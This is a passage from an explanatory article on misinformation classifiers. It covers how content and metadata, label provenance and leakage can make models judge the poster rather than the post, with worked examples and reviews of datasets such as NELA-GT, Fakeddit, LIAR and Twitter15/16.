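# Content and metadata in misinformation classifiers: testing whether a model judges the post or the poster

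## What a misinformation classifier is given and what it predicts

A misinformation classifier is a program that labels a social media post, news article or single statement, usually as "true" or "false". Misinformation is false information, whatever the motive. Zhou and Zafarani (2020), in *A Survey of Fake News*, reserve "disinformation" for falsehoods spread to mislead. Researchers usually build these classifiers with machine learning. They collect items that people have already labelled and train a model to predict those labels from whatever the dataset records about each item.

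Xiao and Mayer (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed 248 papers on automated misinformation detection and found that about 70% of those with performance figures claimed more than 80% accuracy on at least one task. But they concluded that fully automated methods have limited success against misinformation written by people, and they note that in October 2023 Twitter's former head of trust and safety still described large-scale detection as a hard problem with no general solution. Part of the gap between reported accuracy and actual success arises because classifiers receive a good deal of information besides a post's claim and can score well by using it.

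### One post, field by field

In an invented example, an account named HarbourWatch writes at 21:14 on a Tuesday in March: "The city has shut the northern water plant after finding lead in the supply." The post includes a photograph of a padlocked gate. The account is eight months old and has 212 followers, and fact-checkers have rated three of its earlier posts false and none true. By the next morning, 1,900 people have shared the post, and several comments call it a hoax.

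The post's content is the claim it makes, in text, image or video. Here, that means the sentence, and the photograph to the extent that it suggests somebody has locked the plant. Everything else recorded about the post is metadata. Classifiers commonly use both; *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (2026) describes the dominant approach as classification over claims, evidence and metadata.

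A model works on numbers, so each field must be converted into them. For the text, a simple system counts the words and gives rare ones more weight, while a larger system runs the sentence through a language model and uses the list of numbers it outputs. An image model does the same for the photograph. If the same picture appeared in a dozen false posts in the training data, its numbers alone may lead the classifier to label a new post "false", regardless of how the picture relates to the post's claim.

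Account history is what the dataset records about the poster's past, here the eight months, the 212 followers and the three false ratings. Engagement covers likes, shares and comments, the users who made them, and their timing. *Fake News Detection on Social Media* (Shu, Sliva and colleagues, 2017) represents each engagement as a triple of user, post and time, so the 1,900 shares become 1,900 rows from which a model can compute how fast the story spread and what sort of account shared it. Posting time can be a single number, such as the count of days since the first date in the dataset, which is used in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (Thibault, Curtis and colleagues, 2024).

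If HarbourWatch had linked to an article, the site carrying the article would be the publisher, and HarbourWatch would only be the account that shared it. The literature is imprecise about how to classify the publisher. Shu and colleagues count the author or publisher as "news content", so a paper may call its model content-based even though the model is given the publisher's name.

### Labels, training and scores

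The label is the answer the model should reproduce. An item-level label comes from checking that one item. For example, the LIAR dataset from *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (Wang, 2017) contains 12,836 short statements, each rated by an editor at the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Source-level labels take less work because every item from a publisher gets the same label, based on the publisher's reputation.

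The developer then divides the labelled items, usually at random, into a training set for fitting the model and a test set for counting its mistakes. Testing on held-back items shows whether the model has only memorised its training items, but not whether it relies on a pattern found in both sets. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and to predict pneumonia from that hospital's rate of the disease. A cue like the token is called a shortcut. In misinformation data, a shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the dataset but does not bear on whether the claim is true.

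Accuracy is the share of test items that the model gets right. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) point out in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* that it is misleading when one class is rare. If 950 of 1,000 posts are true, a program that labels every post "true" is 95% accurate but finds no misinformation.

F1 looks at one class at a time. For the class "false", precision is the share of flagged posts that really are false, and recall is the share of false posts that the model flags. The formula is

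F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which stays low unless both are high. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of the classes, however many items each class holds. The program that always answers "true" gets an F1 of 0.97 on true posts and 0 on false ones, hence a macro-F1 of 0.49. That is close to the 50% that Thibault and colleagues use as the baseline for random guessing between two classes. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found a second formula in use under the same name, which averages precision and recall over the classes before combining them. The two results can differ by as much as 0.5, so anyone comparing papers should find out which formula each one used.

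### Three questions under one name

"Misinformation detection" can mean asking whether a claim is true. This requires verification, in which a person or program compares the claim with evidence, here by finding the water company's notice or phoning the plant. It can also mean asking whether a source is usually reliable. HarbourWatch's three false ratings are some evidence about that, even before anyone reads the new post. Or it can mean asking whether a post resembles earlier false ones in how it spreads, who shares it and how it sounds.

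If the plant really has shut, the claim is true, even though the source has a poor record and the overnight burst of shares may look just like the one that spread last month's hoax. A classifier that returns "false" is wrong about the claim, though its answer is defensible as a judgment of the source and the pattern of sharing.

*CrediBench* (2025) treats rating sources as a separate task, and notes that the vast majority of misinformation datasets work at the level of claims instead. Methods that rely on spread cannot work until people have shared the post, as *A parameter-efficient three-branch architecture for multimodal misinformation detection with limited annotations* (2025) observes. A problem arises when a model predicts something other than what its paper set out to predict. Xiao and Mayer recorded the stated and the actual target of each paper in their review. They found that about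 60% of the papers that set out to judge single claims, and all of the papers on whole articles, used what they term proxy targets, such as writing style, the reputation of the source or the responses of commenters.

A model without metadata can still judge a post by its resemblance to earlier false ones, without verifying its claims. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, trained detectors on text in which, for example, the false items were mostly negative in tone and the true ones mostly positive, then tested them with the pairing reversed. Accuracy fell on most of their datasets. For at least half the claims in the 29 datasets that Thibault and colleagues examined, the text alone is not enough to determine whether the claim is true.

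### Four ways metadata can predict a label

When a metadata field does predict the label, the developer needs to know why, because the remedy depends on it.

The labels may themselves come from the metadata. Shu and colleagues describe a dataset labeled by BS Detector, a browser extension that checks the links on a page against a manually compiled list of unreliable domains. A model that is given the domain can reconstruct this list, and its test score then measures how well it has done so. Adding more data labeled the same way will not fix this, so the dataset needs new labels.

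Metadata may coincide with the label because of how the compilers collected the data. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a popular corpus that pairs 21,417 real articles from a single newswire with 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checking organisations had flagged. The two halves had no subject headings in common, so a classifier given the heading and none of the text reached an F1 of 1.000, even though nobody had defined "fake" by heading. The same can happen with dates if the compilers gather the true items in one period and the false ones in another.

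The link between an account's features and false posts may also be real. Kumar and Shah (2018), in *False Information on Web and Social Media*, report a study by Vosoughi and colleagues that covered more than 126,000 cascades of shared stories on Twitter over 11 years. The human accounts that spread false stories were newer and less active than others and had fewer followers. HarbourWatch fits that description. A platform could reasonably expect the tendency to hold next month too, but it describes a population of accounts, and a single account that fits it can still post something true, since someone with 212 followers who lives beside the water plant may be the first to see the gate locked.

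*Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (2023) describes a further weakness of the track records in LIAR. PolitiFact may check a speaker's few controversial false statements and skip many uncontroversial true ones, which would make the speaker look less truthful than they are. A newly created account also has no track record.

Finally, the information may not have existed when the prediction was due. LIAR comes with a count of each speaker's past ratings, and Wang warns that the count includes the statement being judged. If a speaker has only one statement in the collection and it was rated false, the speaker's record shows only that rating, and the model can copy the answer from it unless the developer subtracts it first. Engagement data raises the same problem less obviously. A classifier meant to judge HarbourWatch's post at 21:15 cannot use the 1,900 shares or the comments calling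 it a hoax, although a dataset compiled months later will contain both. The point-in-time rule excludes them because it allows a model to use only information that existed when the prediction was due.

Labels defined from metadata, lopsided collection and facts from the future are all forms of leakage, which *Leakage in data mining* (2012) defines as bringing in information about the target "that should not be legitimately available". They raise the test score through information that would be missing or uninformative in real use. The link between young accounts and false stories, by contrast, persists in real use, so cleaning the data does not remove it, and the developer has to decide how much weight to give it. A single field can combine several of these faults, as a speaker's record in LIAR does.

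### A thousand posts

An invented example shows how a real link between reputation and truth affects a test score. Of 1,000 posts, reputable accounts wrote 450 true and 50 false ones, and disreputable accounts wrote 100 true and 400 false ones. One classifier uses only reputation, labeling every post from a reputable account "true" and every post from a disreputable account "false." The other uses only the post's content and is right 80% of the time in every group.

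| Posts | Number | Reputation rule right | Content model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputable account, true | 450 | 450 | 360 |
| Reputable account, false | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| Disreputable account, true | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Disreputable account, false | 400 | 400 | 320 |
| All | 1,000 | 850 | 800 |

The rule has higher accuracy than the content model, 85% to 80%. It also has the higher macro-F1, 0.85 to 0.80, so changing the metric does not reveal the problem. The problem shows in the two middle rows, which contain the 150 off-pattern posts (false posts from reputable accounts and true posts from disreputable ones). The rule classifies none of these correctly, while the content model classifies 120 correctly. They include the respected newspaper's mistake and the crank's correct warning about the water, cases where a list of bad accounts does not help.

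The rule's accuracy is 100% minus the share of off-pattern posts, so it beats a content model with 80% accuracy on any test set where fewer than 20% of posts are off-pattern. But if the people behind 100 of the 400 disreputable false posts get hold of reputable accounts and post from those instead, the number of off-pattern posts rises to 250 and the rule's accuracy drops to 75%, while the content model's stays at 80%.

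Giving one model both inputs does not solve this. Suppose a developer trains it for accuracy on the original 1,000 posts, using the account's reputation and the content model's yes-or-no verdict as inputs. Among reputable posts that the content model calls false, 90 are true and 40 are false, so "true" remains the better answer. Disreputable posts that the content model calls true are evenly split, with 80 true and 80 false. No combination of the two inputs can therefore beat 85%, and the trained model can ignore the content without losing accuracy. A content model that also reported its confidence might break the tie. Verma makes the general point that training for a low error rate does not favour content that bears on truth over signs of where an item came from, and that the model will use those signs if they are easier to extract.

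Because of the tie, two models with the same inputs can both score 85% on these posts. One ignores the content and gets none of the off-pattern posts right. The other uses the content model's prediction for posts from disreputable accounts and gets 80 of the off-pattern posts right.

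## Checking where the labels came from

A test score measures how often a model agrees with the labels, so its meaning depends on how the dataset's compilers assigned them. A developer can usually learn this from the dataset's paper and documentation before training a model. The most important question is whether each item was labeled individually or took its label from a rating of something larger, such as a publisher, a community or an event.

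Suppose a dataset holds 500 articles from a low-rated site, all labelled "false", and 500 from a high-rated site, all labelled "true". Suppose also that 30% of the low-rated site's articles are accurate and, for simplicity, that all of the high-rated site's are. A model that identifies only the site would match every label and score 100%, but it would call 150 accurate articles false, so its real accuracy would be 85%. A model that checked every claim without error would disagree with the labels on those 150 articles and score 85%, so the benchmark would rank it below the first model.

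### Labels by publisher: NELA-GT

NELA-GT is a series of large news collections with source-level labels. The first, *NELA-GT-2018* (Nørregaard, Horne and Adali, 2019), contains 713,534 articles from 194 outlets, collected from their feeds twice a day for ten months. Its outlet ratings were copied from eight assessment sites, including NewsGuard, whose journalists score news websites, and Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades outlets on factual reporting and political leaning. Forty of the outlets had no rating from any of the eight sites.

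Such ratings measure more than whether a site's content is true. Nørregaard and colleagues describe NewsGuard's score as the sum of nine criteria worth 100 points in total, with a pass mark of 60. A site earned 22 points for not repeatedly publishing false content, and a combined 25 for disclosing its ownership, marking advertisements, and naming its authors and the people in charge. A site that failed only the criterion on false content would have scored 78 and passed.

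The labels also changed from one edition to the next. *NELA-GT-2019* (Gruppi, Horne and Adalı, 2020) dropped NewsGuard's ratings after the site put up a paywall, and carried over old ratings from one assessment site that had closed and two that had stopped updating. It also introduced a three-way label based on Media Bias/Fact Check alone. An outlet is "unreliable" if that site lists it as conspiracy or pseudoscience or grades its factual reporting low or very low, "mixed" if the grade is mixed, and "reliable" if the grade is high or very high. *NELA-GT-2020* (2021) then nearly doubled the number of outlets to 519, mostly by adding fringe ones. In *NELA-GT-2022*, which has 1,778,361 articles from 361 outlets, Media Bias/Fact Check was the only source of labels left, and Gruppi, Horne and Adali (2022) urged users to compare it with others where they could. If a paper mentions only "NELA-GT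 labels", readers can't tell which ratings it used.

In *Yesterday's News*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024) merged the editions covering 2017 to 2022 and found the labels so inconsistent, and errors so frequent, that they relabelled everything. About 22% of the articles they relabelled were duplicates. Their new labels are Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings as of October 2024, so the label on a 2017 article may be a rating its publisher received up to seven years later. They report that these ratings seldom change, but if an outlet did decline, its older articles are labelled with its later rating.

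Even a correct and current outlet rating can give an article the wrong label. Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, give the example of a Daily Mail report from September 2018 that the politician Roy Moore was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen. The report was sound and closely resembled what highly rated outlets ran that day, but it was labelled "unreliable" because the newspaper had a low rating. Some compilers have labelled Facebook posts in the same way, using a rating of the page that published them.

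### Labels by Reddit community: Fakeddit

The Fakeddit dataset pairs the titles of Reddit posts with their images. Nakamura, Levy and Wang (*r/Fakeddit*, 2019) collected 1,063,106 posts from 22 subreddits (Reddit's themed communities) and gave every post in a subreddit the same label. Posts from "usnews" and "mildlyinteresting" count as true. Posts from "theonion" count as satire and those from "propagandaposters" as misleading content, and the two-way version of the labels treats both as false.

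The quality checks tested whether posts fitted their subreddit's theme, and none tested whether a given post was true. Subreddit moderators had already removed posts that broke their rules. The compilers then discarded every post with a score (upvotes minus downvotes) below 1, assuming that users downvote posts that don't belong. Engagement therefore helped determine which posts are in the dataset. Finally, the compilers read ten posts from each subreddit and kept the subreddit only if all ten fitted its theme.

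A subreddit's theme is often a poor guide to whether a post is misleading. One of the "false" subreddits is "pareidolia", where people post pictures of objects that seem to have faces. Nobody there is deceived, yet an unaltered photograph of a house with an honest caption gets the label "false connection". A photograph of a genuine wartime poster gets "misleading content". The compilers also assumed, without checking, that the news stories in "usnews", a "true" subreddit, were accurate.

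Nakamura and colleagues had two researchers label 150 posts by hand into six categories. The researchers' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.54, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This compares the researchers only with each other, so it doesn't show how often the subreddit labels are right.

A model can infer the subreddit from a title's wording. Fakeddit's compilers say they deleted giveaway words such as "PsBattle" and "colorized" from the titles. Yet when Zhou and colleagues trained a simple word-counting model on the dataset, both words were among the five strongest signals for their class. That model reached 86.91% accuracy on the two-way task, slightly above the 86.44% reported for BERT, a much larger language model. *Unveiling Modality Bias* (2025) still uses Fakeddit as its real-world benchmark and calls it the largest misinformation dataset that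 combines text and images.

### Labels by event and by individual fact-check

A compiler can also rate an event or story and apply the rating to everything written about it. CREDBANK, for example, links 60 million tweets to news events that paid crowd workers rated for credibility. The typical error is to mislabel posts that discuss a rumour without endorsing it. If the water plant closure in the HarbourWatch example turned out to be invented, an event label would mark as false both the post and the comments calling it a hoax. Verhoeven and colleagues note that the PolitiFact part of FakeNewsNet, another widely used collection, similarly applies the rating of one claim to the whole article in which it appears.

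Item-level labels avoid these errors but take a lot of work to produce. BuzzFeed News needed five journalists to check the 1,627 articles in its 2016 election dataset. The labeled items are also unrepresentative, because fact-checkers choose what to check. *Construction of Large-Scale Misinformation Labeled Datasets from Social Media Discourse* (Sharma, Ferrara and Liu, 2022) points out that they usually choose by relevance or popularity. Widely shared items are therefore overrepresented, and opinion and speculation mostly drop out because nobody can verify them.

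Some datasets combine labelling methods. In the GossipCop part of FakeNewsNet, which covers celebrity news, Verhoeven and colleagues found that articles in only one class were checked individually. The compilers filled the other class with articles from publishers they associated with that class, so a model can separate the two by publisher. Zhou and colleagues list the whole of FakeNewsNet as labelled by article, so the dataset's own description needs to be checked even when a survey includes a summary table.

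| What receives the rating | Example | Items per rating | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | NELA-GT-2018 | about 3,700 articles | Accurate articles from poor outlets, false ones from good outlets |
| Reddit community | Fakeddit | about 48,000 posts | The community's theme replaces the truth of the post |
| Event or story | CREDBANK | every post about the event | Posts denying a rumour get the rumour's label |
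| Single item | LIAR | one | Popular and checkable items are overrepresented |

### Testing reputation labels on checked articles

Whether errors in source-level labels matter depends on what a model learns from them. In an early test, described in *The Data Challenge in Misinformation Detection*, Torabi Asr and Taboada (2018) trained a classifier on reputation labels and ran it on articles that people had assessed one by one.

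The training data came from a collection of roughly 20,000 articles from eight sources in four classes: trusted news, satire, hoax and propaganda. Each article's label was the class of its source. The classifier was a support vector machine, a standard method that fits a boundary between classes, and its only input was weighted word counts. It reached an F1 of 0.96 on the development data and 0.75 on a test set from different websites.

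They then tried it on three sets of individually assessed articles:

- 360 articles, half satirical and half legitimate, with matched topics. Performance dropped considerably, and the model gave the satirical articles much the same mix of labels as the legitimate ones.
- 1,380 articles about the 2016 US election, which BuzzFeed had rated for truth. "Hoax" was the model's most frequent answer in every category, including the 1,090 articles rated mostly true.
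- 145 articles on varied topics, matched to ratings by the fact-checking site Snopes. Here the model's "hoax" and "propaganda" answers lined up fairly well with the false ratings.

Torabi Asr and Taboada reported these results as a chart of the model's answers, without F1 scores. A single score would have been hard to define, since "propaganda" is not a rating for truth. Although the answers correlated with the actual ratings in every set, Torabi Asr and Taboada concluded that reputation-based training was not enough to predict the truthfulness of most articles. They suspected that the model relied on topic, because it did best where topics varied and worst where true and false articles covered the same subject.

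The Snopes set also exposed a weakness in item-level labels. About 4,000 articles linked from Snopes pages were collected automatically, and each was paired with the rating of the claim on its page. A manual check of 312 articles found that only 145 supported the claim. Another 125 gave background, 38 were irrelevant or garbled, and the remaining four were ambiguous or argued against the claim. The first two annotators disagreed on nearly half of the 312. Training on the raw pairs would have meant labeling most articles with the rating of a claim they didn't support.

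These results are eight years old and come from a word-counting model, but later work with larger models mostly supports them. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy fell by more than ten points on publishers that were not in the training data, and *Exploring Bias in Data and Models for Misinformation Detection from Text* partly confirmed their finding that models trained on NELA-GT-2018 learn the style of particular sites.

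By contrast, *Identifying Misinformation from Website Screenshots* (2021) cites two studies in which training on site labels and testing on article labels reduced accuracy only negligibly, and attributes this to a strong correlation between the two kinds of label. If an outlet publishes little except fabrications, its rating is nearly as good as a fact-check of each article. Whether site labels can stand in for article labels therefore depends on how closely the two match in a given dataset, and that has to be measured.

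### The Rutgers comparison

A team led from Rutgers University measured it for US political news. *Misinformation Detection Algorithms and Fairness across Political Ideologies* (Park, Mergerson and colleagues, 2023) used 1,000 articles from NELA-GT-2018, all from the first ten days of February 2018, with equal numbers from left- and right-leaning outlets and from outlets that NewsGuard rated high and low. Two doctoral students in journalism, one of them a former professional fact-checker, checked the articles against existing fact-checks, primary documents and coverage in reputable newspapers. After they set aside articles that were off topic, politically neutral or unverifiable, 706 remained: 516 mostly true, 169 a mix of true and false, and 21 mostly false. The team counted the last two groups as "fake".

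For the 662 articles whose outlets had both a credibility rating and a left or right label, the results were:

| Outlet's rating | Articles | Mostly true | Mixed or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 368 | 250 | 118 |
| High | 294 | 222 | 72 |

The outlet's rating matched the article's own label in 340 cases, or 51%, which Park and colleagues compare to flipping a coin. Given how many articles fell in each group, two unrelated sets of labels would have agreed about 48% of the time, so the outlet's rating added very little information about the article. Outlets with the same low rating also differed widely in their share of mostly true articles. At Palmer Report, 16 of 63 articles (25%) were mostly true, close to the 30% in the calculation above, while at Shareblue 55 of 62 (89%) were. For political leaning, by contrast, the outlet's label matched the article's in 95% of cases.

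The 51% figure should not be applied to other data, because the sample covers only ten days and one subject and excludes satire. The figure also depends on counting mixed articles as fake. The coders' agreement on credibility was acceptable but not high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73, where 1 is perfect. Park and colleagues note that Sharma and colleagues found source and article labels largely consistent for tweets.

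The team then trained a classifier on the article-level labels, using hand-designed features such as sentence structure, emotional tone and partisan vocabulary. It was right 74.5% of the time. In the team's earlier work, the same features and method had reached about 88% with source-level labels. They suggest accuracy was lower this time because recognising an outlet is easier than telling true from false articles within it. That is plausible, but the team trained the two models on different samples, which could account for some of the difference.

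The 74.5% is only slightly better than the 73% a program would have scored by always answering "true", since 516 of the 706 articles were mostly true. The paper instead compares it with 58.9%, its figure for always choosing the more common class.

The same arithmetic applies to the paper's finding on political fairness. The classifier was right on 81.5% of left-leaning articles and 65.9% of right-leaning ones, which the team treats as a sign of bias. But 20% of the left-leaning articles were fake, compared with 36% of the right-leaning ones, so the program that always answers "true" would have scored 80% and 64%. The difference in the share of fake articles could explain most of the gap.

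The choice of labels changed the results of the fairness audit. With article-level labels, the largest disparity between left- and right-leaning articles was in accuracy, whereas with source-level labels it had been in how often the model called them credible. The earlier study's remedy of flipping some uncertain verdicts in favour of the disadvantaged side reduced the accuracy gap only to 9.7 points with these article-level labels, and it lowered overall accuracy to 70.7%. Adjusting the features so that their distributions matched on both sides cut the gap to 2.4 points, with overall accuracy at 75.2%.

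### What source-level labels can support

Source-level labels save work because one rating covers thousands of articles. The rating also applies to a new article as soon as a rated outlet publishes it, whereas a fact-check may appear after the story has left the news. Nørregaard and colleagues add that propaganda can mislead without stating anything false, which a true-or-false verdict on a claim would miss. A collection taken directly from outlets also includes ordinary articles that no fact-checker would have picked, so it is closer to what a deployed system would have to classify.

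For some purposes the outlet is the right thing to rate. *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* (2025) uses the ratings of about 4,000 websites to compare narratives across reliable, mixed and unreliable outlets. In *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) predict an outlet's rating from its articles, so the outlet's grade is the correct label. A language model judges each article against search results without being told the outlet's name, and the system then combines the verdicts, giving more weight to recent years. Over 300 outlets and 25,141 articles, it predicted Media Bias/Fact Check's five-level factuality grade with 95% accuracy, up from 90% without the extra weight.

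*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) defends the use of source ratings in recommendation systems because they are available early. When a platform first decides whether to recommend a tweet, nobody has yet judged its claim, but the linked site already has a rating. This is a good reason to let a platform use the rating, but the rating is still not a judgment of the tweet itself.

Training an article classifier on source labels also requires the assumption, stated by Verhoeven and colleagues, that an article from a reliable publisher is more likely to be factual than one from a less reliable publisher. This was true even in the Rutgers sample, though the difference was small (76% against 68%). Verhoeven and colleagues use their labels to measure how much a model's performance falls when topics, years or publishers change, and they assume it would also fall under similar conditions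 with article-level labels. Source-level labels can support such comparisons, and claims about outlets or the average article from a type of outlet. To claim that a model "detects 90% of false articles", researchers need labels from people who checked the articles.

### Questions for the documentation

A developer or reviewer should be able to answer these questions from a dataset's paper and files. If the documentation doesn't cover one, it is safer to assume the less favourable answer.

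- What exactly did somebody rate: the item, the event, the community or the publisher?
- Did the compilers label both classes in the same way? If they checked the false items and took the true ones from trusted publishers, a model can separate the classes by publisher.
- Who gave the ratings, and by what criteria? A rating may reward transparency or a lack of bias as well as accuracy.
- When did the raters make their judgment, and could it have changed since the item appeared?
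- How did the compilers connect a rating to a text? If a program followed links from a fact-checking page, somebody should have confirmed that the linked texts make the claim.
- What happened to satire, opinion, and items that mix true and false statements?
- Which items did the compilers remove, and did engagement play a part in the decision?
- Did anyone check a random sample for truth, and how often did the result match the label? If nobody did, the developer can. Checking 200 randomly chosen items estimates the rate of agreement to within about seven percentage points.

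## Testing account history and engagement on their own

After finding out where the labels came from, a developer can test how well metadata alone predicts them. The test uses a metadata-only baseline, a simple model that receives each item's account history, engagement and publisher but not its content. If a full classifier reaches 92% accuracy and the baseline reaches 90%, the classifier could be relying mostly on metadata. A baseline score of 55% would make that much less likely.

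### Building the baseline

1. Collect the fields. Take everything the full classifier receives about the account, the publisher and the engagement, including names and ID numbers. Leave out anything computed from the post's text, such as its length. Posting time and attached images need tests of their own.
2. Mark the gaps. For each field, add a column recording whether the value is missing. If the compilers gathered true and false items separately, a gap may reveal the class.
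3. Apply the point-in-time rule to likes and shares. If the full classifier uses final counts, run the baseline both ways.
4. Train two simple models. Logistic regression adds up a weight for each field and turns the total into a probability. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, each a series of questions such as "More than 300 shares?", so it can pick up ranges and combinations that a weighted sum misses.
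5. Keep the full classifier's training items, test items and metric.
6. Work out what a model with no information would score.

The first step takes some care because a column may hold more than its name suggests. *Exploring Content-Based and Meta-Data Analysis for Detecting Fake News Infodemic* (Ajao, Garg and Da Costa-Abreu, 2024) combined text and metadata to classify tweets about COVID-19 with 93% accuracy. Its "tweet text" field also held the user's name and location, so deleting the other metadata columns would not leave a content-only model. A metadata-only baseline for this data should include the name and location.

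For accuracy, the chance level in the last step is the share of the most common class in the test set. That is 25% for four equal classes, but about 70% for the tweets in Ajao and colleagues' study, because they rebalanced their data to make most of it non-fake. For any other metric, the developer can score a program that always predicts the most common class, then shuffle the training labels and retrain the baseline a few times to see how much its score varies by luck. The margin for 200 items is again about seven points, so a lead of two or three points on a test set of that size is not evidence that the baseline does better than chance.

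If the metadata-only baseline scores high, metadata could account for the full classifier's result, though the classifier may instead reach the same answers from the text. The developer should rerun the baseline with one field at a time and check whether each strong field predicts the label because of the labelling, the data collection, later information or a real link to misinformation.

A low score is harder to interpret because it applies only to the fields, model and split that the developer tried. Another model may score far higher with the same fields, as an experiment with Facebook likes shows.

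### Facebook posts classified by who liked them

*Some Like it Hoax* (Tacchini, Ballarin and colleagues, 2017) tested whether hoax posts could be identified solely by which users liked them. The team took 14 conspiracy pages and 18 scientific pages on Facebook from an earlier study's list and collected their public posts from the second half of 2016. The 15,500 posts had about 2.4 million likes from 909,236 users. The team labelled every post from a conspiracy page a hoax and every post from a scientific page a non-hoax, without checking individual posts. Hoaxes made up 57.6% of the posts, so a classifier that labelled every post a hoax would have a baseline accuracy of 57.6%.

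The models received no text. For each post, they had only a list of which users had liked it. The first method was logistic regression, which learns a weight for every user. To classify a post, it adds the weights of the users who liked it to get a total y, and computes the probability that the post is not a hoax as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−y)).

Users who mostly like conspiracy posts get negative weights. The method cannot classify a post if everyone who liked it had liked nothing in the training set, because those users have no usable weights.

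The second method, which the team calls harmonic, was designed to get around this by passing information through the network of likes. Every post and every user has a score q between −1 (hoax) and +1 (non-hoax). Training posts stay fixed at −1 or +1, and all other posts start at 0. The method then updates each user's score:

- α = 5.01 + the sum of the positive scores among the posts the user liked
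- β = 5 + the sum of the negative scores among them, with the minus signs dropped
- q = (α − β) / (α + β)

The method updates the unlabelled posts from their likers in the same way, with 5 as both constants, and repeats the whole cycle five times. A post that ends below zero counts as a hoax. The constants stop one or two likes from moving a score very far.

For example, a user who liked five training hoaxes and nothing else has α = 5.01 and β = 10, so q is about −0.33. An unlabelled post with three such likers gets a score of about −0.09. In the next round, that post lowers the score of a fourth person who liked it, even if this person never liked a training post. If the fourth person is also the only one who liked a post on another page, that second post's score falls slightly below zero, and the method classifies it as a hoax. Logistic regression would have no information for classifying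 the second post if its only liker had never liked a training post.

Logistic regression exceeded 99% accuracy and the harmonic method 99.4% when trained on a random 80% of the posts. The harmonic method stayed above 99.4% with only about 80 labelled posts. Of the users with at least two likes, 95% had liked only hoaxes or only non-hoaxes. Even when the data was limited to the 14,139 users who had liked both kinds, logistic regression reached 91.6% accuracy when trained on a tenth of the posts.

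The team then kept whole pages out of training. In 50 runs, they trained on half of the pages and tested on the other half. Logistic regression fell to an average of 71.6%, because it had no weights for many of the users who liked the new pages' posts, while the harmonic method averaged 99.3%. When they held out one page at a time, the harmonic method averaged 99.1%, and its lowest result on any page was 87.3%. A developer who had tried only logistic regression would have concluded that likes are fairly weak evidence about posts from unfamiliar pages.

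In the test that gave the 99.3% result, holding out a page removed only its labels. Its posts and their likes stayed in the network, and many of its regular readers had also liked posts on other pages of the same kind. The method could use those readers' likes to identify which of the two audiences the page belonged to. Since all of a page's posts have the same label, this is enough to label them all correctly. The result is therefore not proof that the method recognises hoaxes on pages it has never seen.

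Suppose one of the conspiracy pages had shared an accurate report that the city had shut its water plant. The page's regulars would have liked it, and the method would have classified it as a hoax, which would have matched its label in the dataset. To test whether likes separate false posts from true ones, the team would have needed labels for individual posts, especially accurate posts on conspiracy pages and false ones on scientific pages, and splitting the existing data differently can't provide those labels.

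The team also collected the likes late, on 27 January 2017, when even the newest posts had been gathering them for almost four weeks. According to earlier research cited in the paper, a hoax's spread peaks in its first two hours. The results do support the narrower use of finding pages whose audience resembles that of known conspiracy pages.

### Two numbers that beat the best rumour detector

A model can use engagement counts to predict a post's label even without information about who the users are. Wu and Hooi (2022), in *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks*, studied three collections of tweets: Twitter15, Twitter16 and PHEME. Each has four classes of about equal size (non-rumours, and rumours that proved true, proved false or stayed unverified), so random guessing would be about 25% accurate. They trained a random forest on two numbers per tweet: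 how many comments and reposts it received, and how many hours these spanned. They compared it with eight existing models on a split that kept all tweets about the same news event in either the training set or the test set.

| Accuracy (%) | Twitter15 | Twitter16 | PHEME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of interactions | 43.0 | 43.3 | 23.2 |
| Time they spanned | 37.1 | 44.9 | 27.3 |
| Both numbers | 44.2 | 55.6 | 26.9 |
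| Best existing model | 42.8 | 44.3 | 43.4 |

On Twitter16, the forest used only the two numbers and beat the best existing model by 11 points, although that model had the tweets' text and the structure of the replies. The Twitter16 test set holds fewer than 200 tweets, so the exact margin is uncertain, but the forest performed far above chance. On Twitter15, it led by about one point, which is too small to matter. On PHEME, the forest did no better than guessing.

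Wu and Hooi trace the difference to how the compilers built the datasets. To balance the classes in Twitter15 and Twitter16, the compilers merged tweets from several earlier collections and added others from verified news accounts. Some of these sources supplied tweets of only one class. In Twitter16, for example, every tweet from a collection first published in *PLOS ONE* has the label "true". Interactions with those tweets spanned about 185 hours on average, compared with 567 to 1,215 hours for the other sources. A short span therefore suggests that a tweet came from the *PLOS ONE* collection and is labelled "true". PHEME comes from a single source, so the forest had no such differences to use.

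None of the existing models took these two numbers as direct inputs, and on Twitter16 the models clearly did not make full use of them. Models that process the timing or the tree of replies are most at risk, since they could reconstruct both numbers. Wu and Hooi's own method reached 64.9% on Twitter16 by adding a summary of the posting account's other tweets. They noticed that most accounts in Twitter15 have posts with only one label, so some of that gain may also come from recognising accounts.

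FakeNewsNet, a larger collection, has the same weakness. Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues (2018) report that all 16,817 "real" articles in its celebrity half, GossipCop, come from one site, E! Online.

Engagement also differs between the classes. By that paper's counts, users retweeted 10.9% of the tweets sharing fake articles in GossipCop, the celebrity half of the dataset, and 2.8% of those sharing real ones. In PolitiFact, the political half, they retweeted 14.2% of the tweets sharing fake articles and 16.8% of those sharing real ones. A model that learned from GossipCop that retweets indicate fake news would be wrong more often than right on PolitiFact. The GossipCop gap may only reflect how people share links to E! Online, although celebrity gossip and politics could also spread differently.

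### A speaker's record in LIAR

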